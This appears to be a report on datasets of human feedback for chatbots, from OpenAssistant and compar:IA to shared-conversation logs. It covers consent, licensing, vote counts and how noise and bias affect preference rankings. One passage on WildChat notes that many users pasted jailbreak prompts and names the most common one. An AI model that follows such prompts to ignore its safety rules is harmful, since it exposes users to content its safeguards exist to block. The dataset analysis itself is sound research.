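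Kilcher and colleagues used the data to train versions of three open models, Pythia, Falcon and LLaMA. The chat rating in the table is an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players, with another language model as the judge.

| Model | Average on common question-answering tests | Chat rating | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) | Not reported | 1110 | 72% |
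| Pythia 12B, before training | 60.33 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pythia 12B, fine-tuned | 60.28 | 997 | 10% |
| Falcon 40B, before training | 72.29 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Falcon 40B, top-ranked conversations only | 74.04 | 1192 | 9% |
| Falcon 40B, mixed with other datasets | 74.40 | 1053 | 13% |
| LLaMA 30B, fine-tuned | 68.03 | 979 | 20% |
| LLaMA 30B, with reinforcement learning | 68.51 | 1068 | 15% |

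One version of Falcon got a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but solved only 9% of the programming problems. Kilcher and colleagues claim consistent gains over the original models on the question-answering tests, though Pythia's score fell slightly. Reinforcement learning raised LLaMA's chat rating but lowered its programming score.

They suspect that the rankings partly caused these uneven gains. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings of answers written by its own model. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked answers by other volunteers, so the reward model learned to judge human writing but was then used to score a model's. Lambert describes this problem when he recommends collecting feedback on a recent version of the model in training.

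### Why the project closed

Contributions had slowed long before the end. The first release added about 1,900 messages a day between 16 January and 12 April 2023, and the second added about 230 a day between then and 5 November. Kilcher and colleagues link the early influx of contributors to YouTube videos about the project.

Kilcher announced the closure in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team was satisfied that others were already training on the dataset but could no longer justify the work of running the servers and moderation teams. Some supporters were bitter. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a complaint on the project's GitHub page, the user JuliaBonita blamed poor leadership and months of near silence. Someone writing for the team replied that all the founders had jobs, companies or other projects, and that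 too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over management.

People kept using the data after the project ended, partly because its licence allows commercial use. Zhang, Lin and colleagues catalogued 129 datasets and chose the first release as one of seven to analyse closely. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst*, part of a software library for reinforcement learning, downloads the April 2023 file and discards conversations with only one exchange. Neither the analysis nor the code uses the larger second release.

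### compar:IA, an arena run by the French state

The French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024. It works much like Arena's battle mode, but it is meant to collect preferences in French and teach the public about chatbots. The paper *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for French data with a figure from Meta's report on Llama 2, an earlier open model whose pre-training text was 0.16% French.

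Visitors first tick a box to consent to the reuse of the data. They vote on the conversation as a whole and can also react to individual messages. When the site reveals the models' names, it also estimates how much electricity the answers used. Visitors need no account and receive no pay, points or badges.

By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had collected over 600,000 prompts from more than 300,000 visitors, and about 89% of the data was in French. Termignon and colleagues report over 250,000 preference votes. The site's home page showed a lower vote count four months later, and the counts in the published files differ from both.

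| Where the figure appears | Date | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The paper by Termignon and colleagues | February 2026 | Over 250,000 |
| compar:IA's *ComparIA*, a profile on a Mozilla site | February 2026 | Over 127,000 votes and 78,000 reactions |
| French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*, the list of published files | June 2026 | 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions |
| Home page of the French Ministry of Culture's arena | June 2026 | 226,277 votes |

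The paper partly explains the discrepancy. Its abstract reports 250,000 preference votes, but its fuller description of the data includes reactions to individual messages in that total. There are probably only around 150,000 votes on whole conversations. The home page doesn't define its counter, which may count each conversation once, however many messages the visitor reacted to. That would put its total between the votes alone and the votes plus reactions. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the published files grew to only about 242,000 by June if the site had already collected 250,000 in February.

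Before publishing conversations, the compar:IA team has a language model search each one for personal data. If it finds any, the team withholds the whole conversation along with its votes and reactions, because masking individual words might miss a name or distort the meaning. About 5% of conversations are withheld this way. According to compar:IA (2026), the team leaves toxic content in so that researchers can study it, whereas OpenAssistant's moderators removed it.

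Researchers may analyse the published answers of proprietary models, and of some open-weight ones, but may not train on them. Of the 104 models available in February 2026, 29 were proprietary. A developer can still have its own model answer the French prompts. When the team surveyed people who had requested the data, 25 replied, and about a third of them were training models.

Early votes may also undervalue open models, which at first ran without a system prompt, while proprietary models usually had one. The team has since made the conditions more consistent but can't correct votes already cast.

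Termignon and colleagues interpret the absence of rewards as a sign that the data reflects spontaneous public interest, but compar:IA's use in schools makes that harder to accept. Teachers use it in workshops, and Pix, a French platform that certifies digital skills, has added it to its AI course. The team expected more than 1.5 million students to use the arena through Pix in 2026. Pupils who compare answers because a lesson requires it are unpaid but hardly volunteers, and they may vote just to finish the exercise. Science and education already account for about a third of the prompt topics. Since compar:IA doesn't record ages or occupations, nobody can separate the pupils' votes from the rest.

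### Aya and the smaller languages

In February 2024, Cohere's research lab published the Aya dataset, which contains about 204,000 prompts with answers in 65 languages. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries, recruited for their fluency in these languages, wrote new examples or corrected existing ones. The languages include Malagasy, Sinhala and Yoruba, none of which appears in OpenAssistant's data.

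Quality control depended on speakers of the same language, who could edit and rate one another's examples, much as OpenAssistant's volunteers labelled replies. This works only if a language has enough active speakers on the platform, which is hardest to achieve for the languages that need the data most. The published dataset has examples for a model to imitate but no rankings of competing answers, so developers can use it for supervised fine-tuning but need another source of preference pairs.

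### What volunteers will and won't do

In OpenAssistant's survey of its volunteers, 62% found the tasks enjoyable, 41% found them repetitive, and over 95% were glad they had contributed. Many said they most enjoyed playing the assistant, although it was the most laborious task and often required research. Respondents differed widely in their reasons for joining, education and knowledge of AI. To keep the work balanced, the project limited prompt writing with the lottery and offered more points for harder tasks.

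compar:IA asks much less of each person and gets much less. Its visitors left fewer than one vote or reaction each on average, against OpenAssistant's 46 tasks. In exchange, it doesn't rely on loyalty. A stream of newcomers can replace those who leave, a language model does the screening that exhausted OpenAssistant's organizers, and the state pays the bills. At first, companies such as Google and Microsoft donated credits for running the models. The team later moved to paying for them itself, which made the costs predictable.

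Both projects supply data that is scarce in public. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found branching conversations in only 2 of their 129 datasets, and signals suitable for training on preferences or rewards in only 16. Paid projects can produce both, and the companies that buy such data may have plenty in French or Danish, but they rarely publish it. Volunteers are a poor source of data on confidential work. Because compar:IA may publish any prompt, people are reluctant to enter such work, and Termignon and colleagues believe that law, health care and internal administration are poorly covered.

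The ministry is now extending compar:IA to smaller languages, starting in Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark. It wants tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each language. By February 2026 it had collected 1,240 prompts in Danish, far more than the 44 Danish messages in OpenAssistant's finished trees.

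## Shared conversations and the right to train on them

Most public chat data comes from people who, unlike OpenAssistant's volunteers, only wanted an answer. Some published their own conversations on sites such as ShareGPT. Others agreed to publication in return for free use of a model (WildChat) or chatted on an arena that later released its logs (LMSYS-Chat-1M). The table also includes ShareChat, a newer collection of published conversations.

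| Collection | Conversations | How they reached outsiders | What users had agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | About 90,000 | Users posted their ChatGPT conversations on a website | Posting the conversation |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | Researchers copied pages that users of five chatbots had made public | Creating a public link |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 (about 3.2 million in a later release) | Researchers offered free use of OpenAI's models | Collection, use and publication |
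| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | An arena released part of its logs | The site's terms of use |

### Conversations that users published

ShareGPT users clicked a button in a browser plugin to put a ChatGPT conversation on a public page. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) reports that the plugin collected over 400,000 conversations, and that 90,000 of them became a dataset before ShareGPT's download interface closed. Other counts differ because people made several copies and cleaned them in different ways. Zhao and colleagues list 94,145 conversations, while Zhang and colleagues kept 181,577 prompts.

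Someone who clicked "share" wanted other people to read the conversation, but did not thereby agree to let them train a model on it. Sharing also isn't a reliable sign that the user liked the answer, since people share chatbot answers because they are useful, funny or badly wrong. Users also choose which conversations to share, which may partly explain why OpenAI's moderation software flagged 0.16% of the user messages in ShareGPT and 6.05% of those in WildChat. About 92% of ShareGPT's text is in English.

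In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, which all let users create public links to conversations. They searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in the format of these links, then copied each page with an automated browser. ChatGPT supplied 72% of the conversations and Claude less than 1%. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) counts 129,584 conversations in a later version of ShareChat filtered by language.

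Yan and colleagues see an advantage in collecting conversations after the fact, because people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. They acknowledge that people share only conversations they consider suitable or valuable. They collected nothing that required a login, and an ethics board approved the work. But a person who sends a link to a friend may not expect anyone else to find it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after some personal ones turned up in search results.

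### Conversations traded for free access

WildChat's users gave the fullest consent of any in these collections. The first screen of the agreement covered research, service improvement and product development, and allowed the researchers to share the data with third parties and keep it for as long as necessary. The second confirmation specifically covered publishing and sharing the data.

Free access attracted an unusual group of users. The chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a site that AI developers use to share models, and people shared the link on Reddit. About 47% of the conversations came from the United States, Russia and China. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity drew people who wanted to write things they would avoid under their own names. Two automatic classifiers together flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of what OpenAI's classifier flagged was sexual.

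Many users pasted in jailbreak prompts, which are texts meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The most common one, "Narotica", appears 3,903 times, from only 211 users. Researchers using *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring these logs, also found a large cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. A developer who wanted examples of ordinary office work would first have to remove a good deal of the data. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded conversations that the chatbot refused immediately and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify.

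The later release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025. Its public version, which leaves out toxic conversations, contains about 3.2 million conversations. An open, free service also attracts automated traffic, which its logs don't label. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes removing 3,099 IP addresses with more than 200 conversations each. These were fewer than 0.2% of the addresses but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the data. The remaining data still had huge spikes in daily traffic that did not look like conversation, so the researchers used only the part from before September 2024.

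### Logs released by an arena

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) between April and August 2023. They came from direct chats, battles and side-by-side comparisons. The site was free to use and did not pay visitors, who had to accept terms of use that allowed LMSYS to release their conversations before they could enter. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) rates this form of consent below WildChat's opt-in, and notes that the LMSYS dataset also contains less information about its users.

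Most visitors were hobbyists and researchers testing new models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and often start with hostile or explicit prompts. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, and Zheng and colleagues found harmful ones it had missed. They kept the unsafe conversations so that others could study them. They also kept duplicates, including groups of near-identical requests that a script had probably submitted.

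Zheng and colleagues left out the votes because they wanted to check the quality of the votes first, so developers have to infer preferences from users' next messages.

### How much the collections differ

Users' messages differ noticeably between collections of real chatbot conversations. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections, including all four in the table above, a conversation came from. They gave it only the user's messages, with telltale markers such as name placeholders removed. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

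Conversations that paid crowdworkers wrote for Anthropic were the easiest to recognize, with 86% identified correctly. Even the two WildChat releases could be told apart 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. When Suh and Chang matched pairs of collections on topic, purpose, length and how users followed up, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points. Rebalancing topics, the usual remedy for a skewed sample, would therefore leave most of the difference in place.

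### Vicuna and what it learned

Vicuna was the best-known early model trained on published conversations. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the team gathered about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, removed some inappropriate or low-quality ones and split up long ones. It then used them to fine-tune LLaMA, Meta's pre-trained model, for about $300 in computing costs. When GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 questions, Vicuna got 92% of ChatGPT's total. LMSYS rounded this to "90%" and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 may also have favoured answers in its own style.

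During training, the team computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation:

loss = −(sum of log P(token)), over the tokens in ChatGPT's answers

P(token) is the probability Vicuna gave to the token ChatGPT wrote, so training made Vicuna more likely to write what ChatGPT had written. Training used the user's messages only as context.

Suppose the tenant had posted the conversation about the heating on ShareGPT. ChatGPT wrote the formal letter, the tenant replied "Too stiff, he's a friend of mine", and ChatGPT wrote a friendlier one. Vicuna would learn to write the stiff letter first and the friendlier one after a complaint, but the complaint would not make the stiff letter less likely as a first answer. This kind of training copies ChatGPT, including the preferences OpenAI had already trained into it, and makes little use of the user's own preferences.

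In a small test, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B. They trained one on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, without using votes, and the other on 39,000 conversations with open models, using visitors' votes to choose the conversations.

| Model | Training data | MTBench score | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | No fine-tuning | 3.95 | 42.4% |
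| Fine-tuned copy | Open models' answers, chosen by votes | 5.86 | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned copy | OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers, no votes | 6.03 | 47.7% |
| Vicuna 7B, version 1.5 | ShareGPT | 6.17 | 49.8% |

Training on unrated answers from stronger models led to a slightly higher MT-Bench score than training on answers from weaker models that people had voted for. But the model trained on the stronger models' answers also had more data to learn from, 33 million tokens against 19 million. Zheng and colleagues add that the logs may contain some of the test questions. Both kinds of chat data had a larger effect than the difference between them, raising the score from 3.95 to about 6.

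### What replaced the practice

In June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) announced new versions of Vicuna, trained on a larger set of shared conversations. Training on such conversations has since lost most of its value, because the open models that developers start from have usually gone through post-training already. Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated Vicuna's recipe in *ReSURE* on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using 20,000 training examples from each collection. The model's MTBench score was 7.13 before the training, 6.08 after training on ShareGPT, 6.20 after OpenAssistant's data and 7.14 after WildChat. Du and colleagues were proposing their own method, so they had some reason to show the old recipe at its weakest. Still, it's plausible that a 2024 model has little to gain from imitating the ChatGPT of 2023.

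Developers now more often keep the users' requests and replace the answers, as Jin's team did with WildChat. Zheng and colleagues suggested this in 2023 because half of the conversations in their dataset were with one version of Vicuna and only 7,304 were with GPT-4. The new answers may come from the developer's own model or from an open model whose licence allows training on its outputs.

Real requests also make good test questions once someone has sorted them. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo grade arena prompts by how well each would test a model. On the 50 highest-rated prompts, voters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5-Turbo 52% of the time, compared with 22% on the 50 lowest-rated. Most people would see no difference between two answers to a prompt like "hello". Zhao and colleagues set aside 14,743 of their conversations for WildBench, the test on which Liu's team later got poor results.

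Zheng and colleagues also used the unsafe conversations to train a small Vicuna model to recognize harmful text. They combined the top 1,000 flagged messages in each of five categories with ordinary messages. On 110 difficult messages, the model did about as well as GPT-4 when both were given one worked example.

The newest use of these logs is to train user models, which are language models that write the person's side of a conversation so that developers can train and test chatbots without waiting for real people. Suh and Chang trained user models on different collections and found that a classifier could tell which collection each model came from, even when all of them talked to the same chatbot about the same goals. The choice of collection also changed how well the chatbots scored. When a company tests its product on simulated users, the results therefore depend on the habits of the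 people whose conversations trained them, such as users of WildChat or the arena.

### ShareLM and contribution on purpose

Don-Yehiya and colleagues created the ShareLM collection as a source of conversations that would keep growing after one-off releases ended. It puts existing datasets, including WildChat and Chatbot Arena's, into one format, and a browser extension adds new conversations. In 2024 it held over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, and nearly all of the conversations came from other people's projects.

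The extension records conversations on supported sites, which at first were ChatGPT and two common interfaces for open models. A banner shows that recording is on and has a button to stop it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, when the user can read, rate or delete them. The extension then uploads any that remain, and a program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers. Users can rate whole conversations and, on one of the interfaces, individual answers. They can also give their age, country and gender.

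Unlike the other collections, ShareLM offers ratings, a record of who its users are, and contributors who chose to contribute. But it has few contributors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the number of users was "still not large". In their trial with ten people, half used the extension's window to rate or delete something. Participants rated the software 4.7 out of 5, but their own everyday use of open models only 2.7.

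### Terms, licences and deletion

Public conversations can still come with conditions on their use. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using ChatGPT's output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Anthropic and Google have similar rules. When LMSYS released Vicuna, it limited the online demo to non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's terms, ShareGPT's privacy practices and LLaMA's licence. It did not publish the training conversations, but other people still circulated copies of ShareGPT data.

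It is less clear whom the rule binds. The person who chatted with ChatGPT accepted OpenAI's terms, but a developer who downloads the published conversation may never have had an account. The rule is also hard to enforce when a dataset has passed through several hands, and it is seldom possible to tell from a chatbot's answers which text it was trained on.

A dataset's licence is a separate matter, because its publisher can't give away rights that belong to someone else.

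| Collection | Licence or condition |
|---|---|
| WildChat, first release | A licence from the Allen Institute for AI, the nonprofit that hosts it |
| WildChat-4.8M | An open data licence that requires credit |
| ShareChat | Non-commercial research only, no attempts to identify people, and the chatbot companies' terms still apply |
| ShareLM extension | The most permissive licence that each model's terms allow |

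A company that trained a rival chatbot on GPT-4's answers could therefore comply with WildChat's licence and still breach OpenAI's terms. The French state's arena, compar:IA, avoids this confusion by naming the models whose answers nobody may train on.

Removing personal data from shared conversations is difficult. Zhao and colleagues used software to find names, phone numbers, email addresses and credit card numbers in ten languages. They replaced IP addresses with codes and published locations only down to the state. They acknowledge that a researcher could still link one person's conversations using the code and the browser details. Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations with personal details, and the released text also contains placeholders for names, which Suh and Chang found in 28% of the English conversations. The tenant's message might lose the landlord's name but keep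 the street, the broken boiler and the date, which would be enough for a neighbour to recognise the people involved. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tell their users to assume that no shared text is fully anonymous.

Deleting a conversation works best before the dataset is released. ShareLM users can request the removal of anything they contributed by using the random ID the extension gave them, but according to the terms, someone has probably downloaded an old copy by then. WildChat and the arena required no account, so a visitor who asked for removal would struggle to show which conversations were theirs. Removing a conversation from a dataset also doesn't change models that have already been trained on it.

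### What chatbot companies may do with their own users' chats

Chatbot companies don't need these datasets, because their terms let them use their own logs. The table shows the rules as of late 2025 for the three chatbots and April 2026 for GitHub Copilot. Companies revise these rules often, so a user's own settings page is the safer guide.

| Service | Default for personal accounts | How to refuse | Business accounts |
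|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on chats | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
| Claude | Users had to choose, with the switch already set to "on" | Turn the switch off in the privacy settings | Excluded unless the customer opts in |
| Gemini | Google may train on chats | Turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat | Workspace accounts excluded by default |
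| GitHub Copilot | GitHub may train on prompts, suggestions and surrounding code | Turn off the setting | Business and Enterprise plans excluded |

Two of these defaults were new. Anthropic did not train on ordinary consumer chats until it changed its terms in August 2025. GitHub announced its change in March 2026 and gave users of its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans until 24 April to opt out. The data GitHub listed includes the suggestions a programmer accepts or edits, which covers the actions that Cursor turns into rewards.

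Retention depends on the same choice. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and it set a 30-day period for users who refuse. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period. If the user turns the activity setting off, Google keeps chats for up to 72 hours. Chats that its human reviewers have read can stay for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days unless it has a legal duty to keep the data or has already separated the data from the account.

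If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. Anthropic makes the same exception for feedback, as does Google for feedback that Gemini users send. Users can easily miss this because the rating button sits under a single answer. For example, a tenant who has turned training off and gives a thumbs-down to a stiff letter the chatbot drafted also shares everything written earlier in the conversation about the rent, the landlord and the broken heating.

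Excluding business accounts shows that companies can run a chatbot without training on its conversations when the customer insists. This also leaves much professional work out of the data.

### Whether contributors should be paid or asked

The companies' main answer is that users already get free use of a model in return. Chat companies add that training on conversations improves the product for everyone. Anthropic said in 2025 that the data would help it detect misuse and make later models better at coding and reasoning. GitHub said that using data from Microsoft's own employees had raised the share of suggestions that programmers accept.

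The first half of that answer doesn't apply to people who pay. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, Claude Pro and Copilot Pro get the same default as free users, but they are promised only a better product in return, which they would get whether or not they took part.

The case for payment rests on the idea that conversations are work. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, argued that technology companies treat data as a by-product of consumption when it is something people produce, and that people would produce better data if they were paid. Arena's visitors do part of the work that paid annotators do, and its chief executive says it competes for the same money as vendors of paid annotation.

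The payments would be small, though. Arena's annualized revenue in June 2026 was $100 million. Dividing all of it among the 10 million people Arena counted as monthly visitors would have given each about $10 for the year and left nothing to run the models. Payment would also attract people who chat only for the money, and the operator would have to check them. Paying users might change the data as well. Suh and Chang's classifier recognized paid crowdworkers' conversations more easily than any others, although those workers also had instructions to follow and a weaker model to talk to.

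Asking for consent costs less than paying for data, and WildChat shows that a clear request need not ruin a project. But WildChat required consent to use its chatbot. When people can use the same chatbot without contributing, as with ShareLM, few seem to contribute. A company that switched from opt-out to opt-in would probably lose most of its data and keep a less typical group of users. That loss would hurt the company and perhaps its product, but it also suggests that many people who stay in by default have never decided whether to share their data.

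Users can consent only for themselves, even if they are well paid and have read every clause of the terms. For example, a tenant's conversation might describe a landlord who has never used the chatbot and was not asked for consent.

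## How the volume compares with contracted data

When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it reported about 1.4 million comparisons by paid raters. Arena claims more than 50 times as many votes, and Cursor's Tab model receives that many requests about every five minutes. These counts make contracted data look less important than it is, because many of the unpaid interactions contain no judgment, and a judgment from a passing user may be worth less than one from a trained rater.

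### Published counts and their units

Companies rarely publish how much preference data they buy, so recent counts come mostly from researchers and vendors. One count comes from Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for studies. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), written by Prolific employees, describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models. For the ranking, 23,404 participants talked to two anonymous models at once and then answered five questions about which was better. The table compares this count with other published ones.

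| Source | Paid | Count | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | No | Over 400 million a day | A request to the model, whether or not the editor shows a suggestion |
| Arena, June 2026 | No | Over 82 million | A vote of any kind |
| Arena's text ranking, November 2026 | No | 9.2 million | A vote that passed Arena's filters |
| OpenAssistant, first release | No | 461,292 | A quality rating of one message |
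| OpenAssistant, first release | No | 161,443 | A message, usually written by a volunteer |
| compar:IA, February 2026 | No | Over 250,000 | A vote on a conversation or a reaction to one message |
| WildReward's training data | No | About 186,000 | A label that a language model gave an answer, mostly from the user's reply |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Yes | About 1.4 million | A comparison of two answers |
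| Anthropic's early data | Yes | 338,704 | A conversation with a rater |
| HUMAINE, 2026 | Yes | 119,890 | An answer to one of the five questions |
| BlenderBot 3x | Yes | 22,928 | A verdict of good or bad on one answer |

OpenAssistant's volunteers supplied about as many comparisons as Prolific's panel did for HUMAINE, although the raw counts make the volunteer project look many times larger. HUMAINE's 119,890 answers come from about 24,000 comparisons. OpenAssistant's volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks to produce the whole release, but its finished trees would give about 31,000 preference pairs if each had the planned nine messages.

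Vendors' own counts can be ambiguous too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports a later size for HUMAINE of 174,000 votes on 33 models. If that figure also counts each of the five questions as a separate vote, it represents about 35,000 comparisons.

Contracted volume may be much larger than the table suggests. *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a note by Asplund at the research firm Sacra, reports that the vendor Mercor charges developers $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade answers, and that its annualized revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026. If all that money came from such work, it would pay for 10 to 33 million hours a year. At 15 minutes each, that is 40 to 130 million judgments a year, in the same range as everything Arena has collected since 2023. The real number is probably lower, since vendors also sell written answers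 and other work, but published sets contain only a small part of what developers buy.

### From conversations to usable labels

Most conversations end without a judgment. By Angelopoulos's totals, Arena collects about 12 votes per 100 conversations. The table compares this rate with those of two other projects.

| Project | Raw material | Labels | Labels per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, all votes | 700 million conversations | 82 million | 12 |
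| Arena, votes in the text ranking | 700 million conversations | 9.2 million | 1.3 |
| WildReward | About 3.2 million conversations | 186,000 | 6 |
| compar:IA | 600,000 prompts | About 150,000 votes | 25 |

The second row understates the yield for text, because the 700 million conversations also cover images, video and web development. compar:IA has a higher yield partly because all its visitors compare two models, whereas many people use Arena to chat with just one. The compar:IA count of 150,000 votes is an estimate that leaves out reactions to single messages.

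Peng and colleagues reduced WildReward's yield by filtering by language and dropping requests of fewer than five words, answers of fewer than ten, and conversations with more than 20 earlier turns. Most of the remaining replies were neutral.

Longer tasks give fewer labels for the same amount of use. A month after Arena launched its agent mode, visitors were sending it over five million turns a month. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week, which suggests about seven turns per task. The measure of confirmed success uses only the last "approve" or "disapprove" in a task, so those seven turns yield at most one explicit judgment.

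For ChatGPT, only the number of messages is public. Chatterji and colleagues report 2.627 billion a day on consumer plans in June 2025. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news story, relays an interview in which Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, gave a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026. If each user still sends as many messages as in July 2025, the total is now about 4.4 billion a day. The rating rates in the table are assumptions for illustration, not OpenAI's figures.

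| Assumed share of answers rated | Ratings a day, June 2025 | Ratings a day, November 2026 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.6 million | 4.4 million |
| 1% | 26 million | 44 million |

The lower rate is close to the estimate of one to two ratings per thousand answers implied by OpenAI's published sample. Even at that rate, ChatGPT's users would have produced as many ratings in 13 hours of June 2025 as Llama 2 had comparisons. But 86% of the ratings would probably be thumbs-up, leaving about 370,000 thumbs-down a day, and none of the ratings would come with a second answer to compare.

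Cursor's count also shrinks because the editor hides low-confidence suggestions. If it showed a suggestion for only 1 request in 100, programmers would still make four million accept-or-reject decisions a day. Each decision would show only whether that programmer wanted that edit at that moment.

### When volume makes up for noise

Large numbers of careless judgments can be as useful as small numbers of careful ones if the mistakes are random. Suppose model A deserves to win a share p of its votes against model B, and each vote is recorded correctly with probability q. Otherwise the vote goes to the wrong model. A's recorded share is then

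recorded share = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½)

Random errors thus shrink A's lead without reversing it. If A deserves 55% and 70% of votes are right, A gets 52%. To detect a lead, a developer needs enough votes for the margin of error, which is roughly 1/√N for N votes, to be smaller than the lead. This gives

votes needed ≈ 1 / [(2q − 1)² × (p − ½)²]

The information in each label is therefore proportional to (2q − 1)². The table applies this to a model that deserves 55%.

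| Share of labels that are right (q) | Information per label, compared with a perfect one | A's recorded share | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 55% | 400 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 54% | 625 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 53% | About 1,100 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 52% | 2,500 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 51% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | No number is enough |

In close contests, such as those between today's leading models, a developer needs four times as many labels that are right 70% of the time as labels that are right 90% of the time. When one answer is plainly better, careful raters hardly ever disagree, and each of their labels can be as informative as about nine of the less accurate labels.

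Paying three people to judge the same answer is a common way to raise q. If each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. By the formula, though, the three labels would carry more information if each were for a different answer (3 × 0.36 = 1.08, against 0.64 for one majority verdict). Repeated labels are still useful for estimating q. A developer can't estimate it from thumbs ratings alone, because only one user judges each answer.

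Checks by other readers can give a rough estimate of how many user labels to discard. For one test set, two members of Peng's team examined about 1,000 labels drawn from users' replies and removed any complaint that either of them thought reflected personal taste rather than a poor answer. They kept 948, rejecting about one label in 20. Because half the set was praise, roughly one complaint in ten failed the check. The test was lenient because both readers could see the complaint before deciding whether it was fair.

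BlenderBot allows a test of the formula itself. Going by the crowdworkers' verdicts, about 70% of the users' ratings were right. If the paid labels were right 90% of the time (an assumption), the two training sets should have been almost equally useful:

- user ratings: 94,428 × 0.16 ≈ 15,100 perfect labels
- paid labels: 22,928 × 0.64 ≈ 14,700 perfect labels

The classifier trained on the paid labels was more accurate (88.8% against 80.7%), and the test's bias towards annotators may not explain the whole gap. Users' mistakes were probably systematic. Most of the disagreement was over thumbs-down ratings, and a classifier trained on such ratings learns to rate certain kinds of good answers as bad.

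### Errors that more votes don't remove

If most raters lean the same way for a reason unrelated to quality, a larger sample reproduces the lean. The formula needs another term, b, for the shared bias:

recorded share = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½) + b

If two models are equally good but one gains four percentage points just from writing longer answers, its recorded share of preferences will settle at 54%.

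| Votes | Recorded share, on average | Margin of error | What the developer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | ±10 points | Too close to call |
| 1,000 | 54% | ±3 points | The longer-winded model is probably better |
| 10,000 | 54% | ±1 point | It is almost certainly better |
| 1,000,000 | 54% | ±0.1 points | It is certainly better |

With 100 votes, the developer would be right to suspend judgment. With a million, the developer would be confident and wrong.

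Length has a large effect on real votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the annotation vendor's ranking, which uses votes from contributors to its projects. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale's researchers suspect that people take the wait as a sign of thought.

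Before Scale corrected for style, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat second. After Scale adjusted for length, formatting and loading time, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Gemini fourth. Both rankings came from the same votes, so more votes of the same kind would not show which is more accurate. Deciding that requires judging how much of a long answer's appeal is deserved.

A developer can correct for a bias in user votes only if it can measure the cause. No formula corrects for users' mistaken beliefs about the topics they ask about, but even a small set of judgments from people who have checked the facts can reveal an error that millions of votes would share.

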